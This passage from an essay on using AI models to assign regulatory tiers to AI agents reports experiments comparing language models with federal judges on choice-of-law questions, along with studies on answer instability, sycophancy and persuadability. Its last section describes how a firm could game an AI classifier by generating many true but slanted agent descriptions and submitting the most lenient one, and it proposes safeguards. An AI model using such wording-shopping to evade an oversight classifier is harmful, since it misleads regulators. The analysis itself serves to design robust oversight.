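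Some judges had to use a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to use a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived. The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

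Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5, 25 times for each version. It reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges did so 52 percent of the time. Other models varied widely:

| Decision-maker | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
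| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

With each version of the case weighted equally, the judges gave the expected answer about 77 percent of the time under the rule and 45 percent under the standard. The gap is large, but each version had fewer than eight judges on average, and Klerman and Spamann describe their evidence that rules constrain more as weak at best. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the state where the accident happened, as the older rule required. That rule, like the accountants' 90 percent threshold, seems to have kept influencing decisions after it was removed from the law.

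The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although they were expected to apply it in 46 percent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, so the standard may have given them more room to do what they thought was fair. An official who sympathized with small companies could use an open standard for agents in the same way.

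Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors. The South Dakota standard used in the experiment allows a judge to weigh several connections. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were there, which is a defensible reading. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard therefore shows that it was consistent and shared the experimenters' reading of the law, but not that the judges who disagreed were wrong.

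GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer every time under the standard and never under the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A trial that used only the standard would have missed this failure, which is a reason to test such systems under both.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The judges were swayed by whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Eric Posner was not sure that this is a virtue, asking in an April lecture: "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also said, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reported the lecture, that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced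 its decision. That would be a problem for a provider that wanted to appeal its agent's tier.

### Harder questions and different models

Both of these cases had fixed facts and an answer that the experimenters had chosen in advance. Models have been less consistent on harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models which side should win in 500 disputes from real cases. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Posner and Saran report that some did so for up to half of the questions. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rate is probably out of date.

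*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal models struggle to tell useful citations from misleading ones and react to superficial changes in formatting. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that experiments that favor using models to interpret legal texts are brittle and often arbitrary.

Different models may also apply different values. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus asked models whether to break a contract when doing so would be profitable overall. On the same cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9 percent of the time and another 100 percent. If a regulator let each firm choose its own AI classifier, the resulting tiers would be similarly incompatible. Requiring one official model would solve this, but choosing it would mean deciding how cautious the law should be.

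The closest test to tiering is the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), in which a system based on a language model sorts descriptions of AI systems into the EU AI Act's risk levels. Of the systems it labeled high-risk, 82 percent belonged in that level (precision 0.82), and it missed 12 percent of those that did (recall 0.88). That might be accurate enough to decide which agents an official should look at first, but not to exempt agents from heavy duties without a further check.

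### An AI classifier for agents

Even a perfectly consistent classifier would depend on the facts it received. In the car accident experiment, nobody disputed where the crash happened. With agents, the facts may be in doubt, such as whether Agent D has access to a payment card or how well Agent B is isolated. AI makes it easier to judge a case, but it doesn't make the provider's description of the agent more reliable.

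It could also create a new kind of gaming. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that legal argument can sway leading models on hard questions, and concludes that anyone using them for official decisions should take this into account. A firm could have another model write many descriptions of an agent, all literally true, and submit the one that got the lightest tier. If each description of a dangerous agent had an independent 5 percent chance of a lenient result, 20 descriptions would give the firm about a 64 percent chance of at least one lenient result.

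Limiting firms to one submission per agent would not help if the classifier were public, because they could test their wording privately. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but firms would no longer know their tier before building an agent. The choice between rules and standards involves much the same trade-off, so AI does not eliminate the distinction.

A safer arrangement would take most of the facts from the agent's settings and logs and exclude the provider's prose. Several different models could then classify each agent, and a person could decide the cases where the models disagreed. The regulator would also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the models agreed, since models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.
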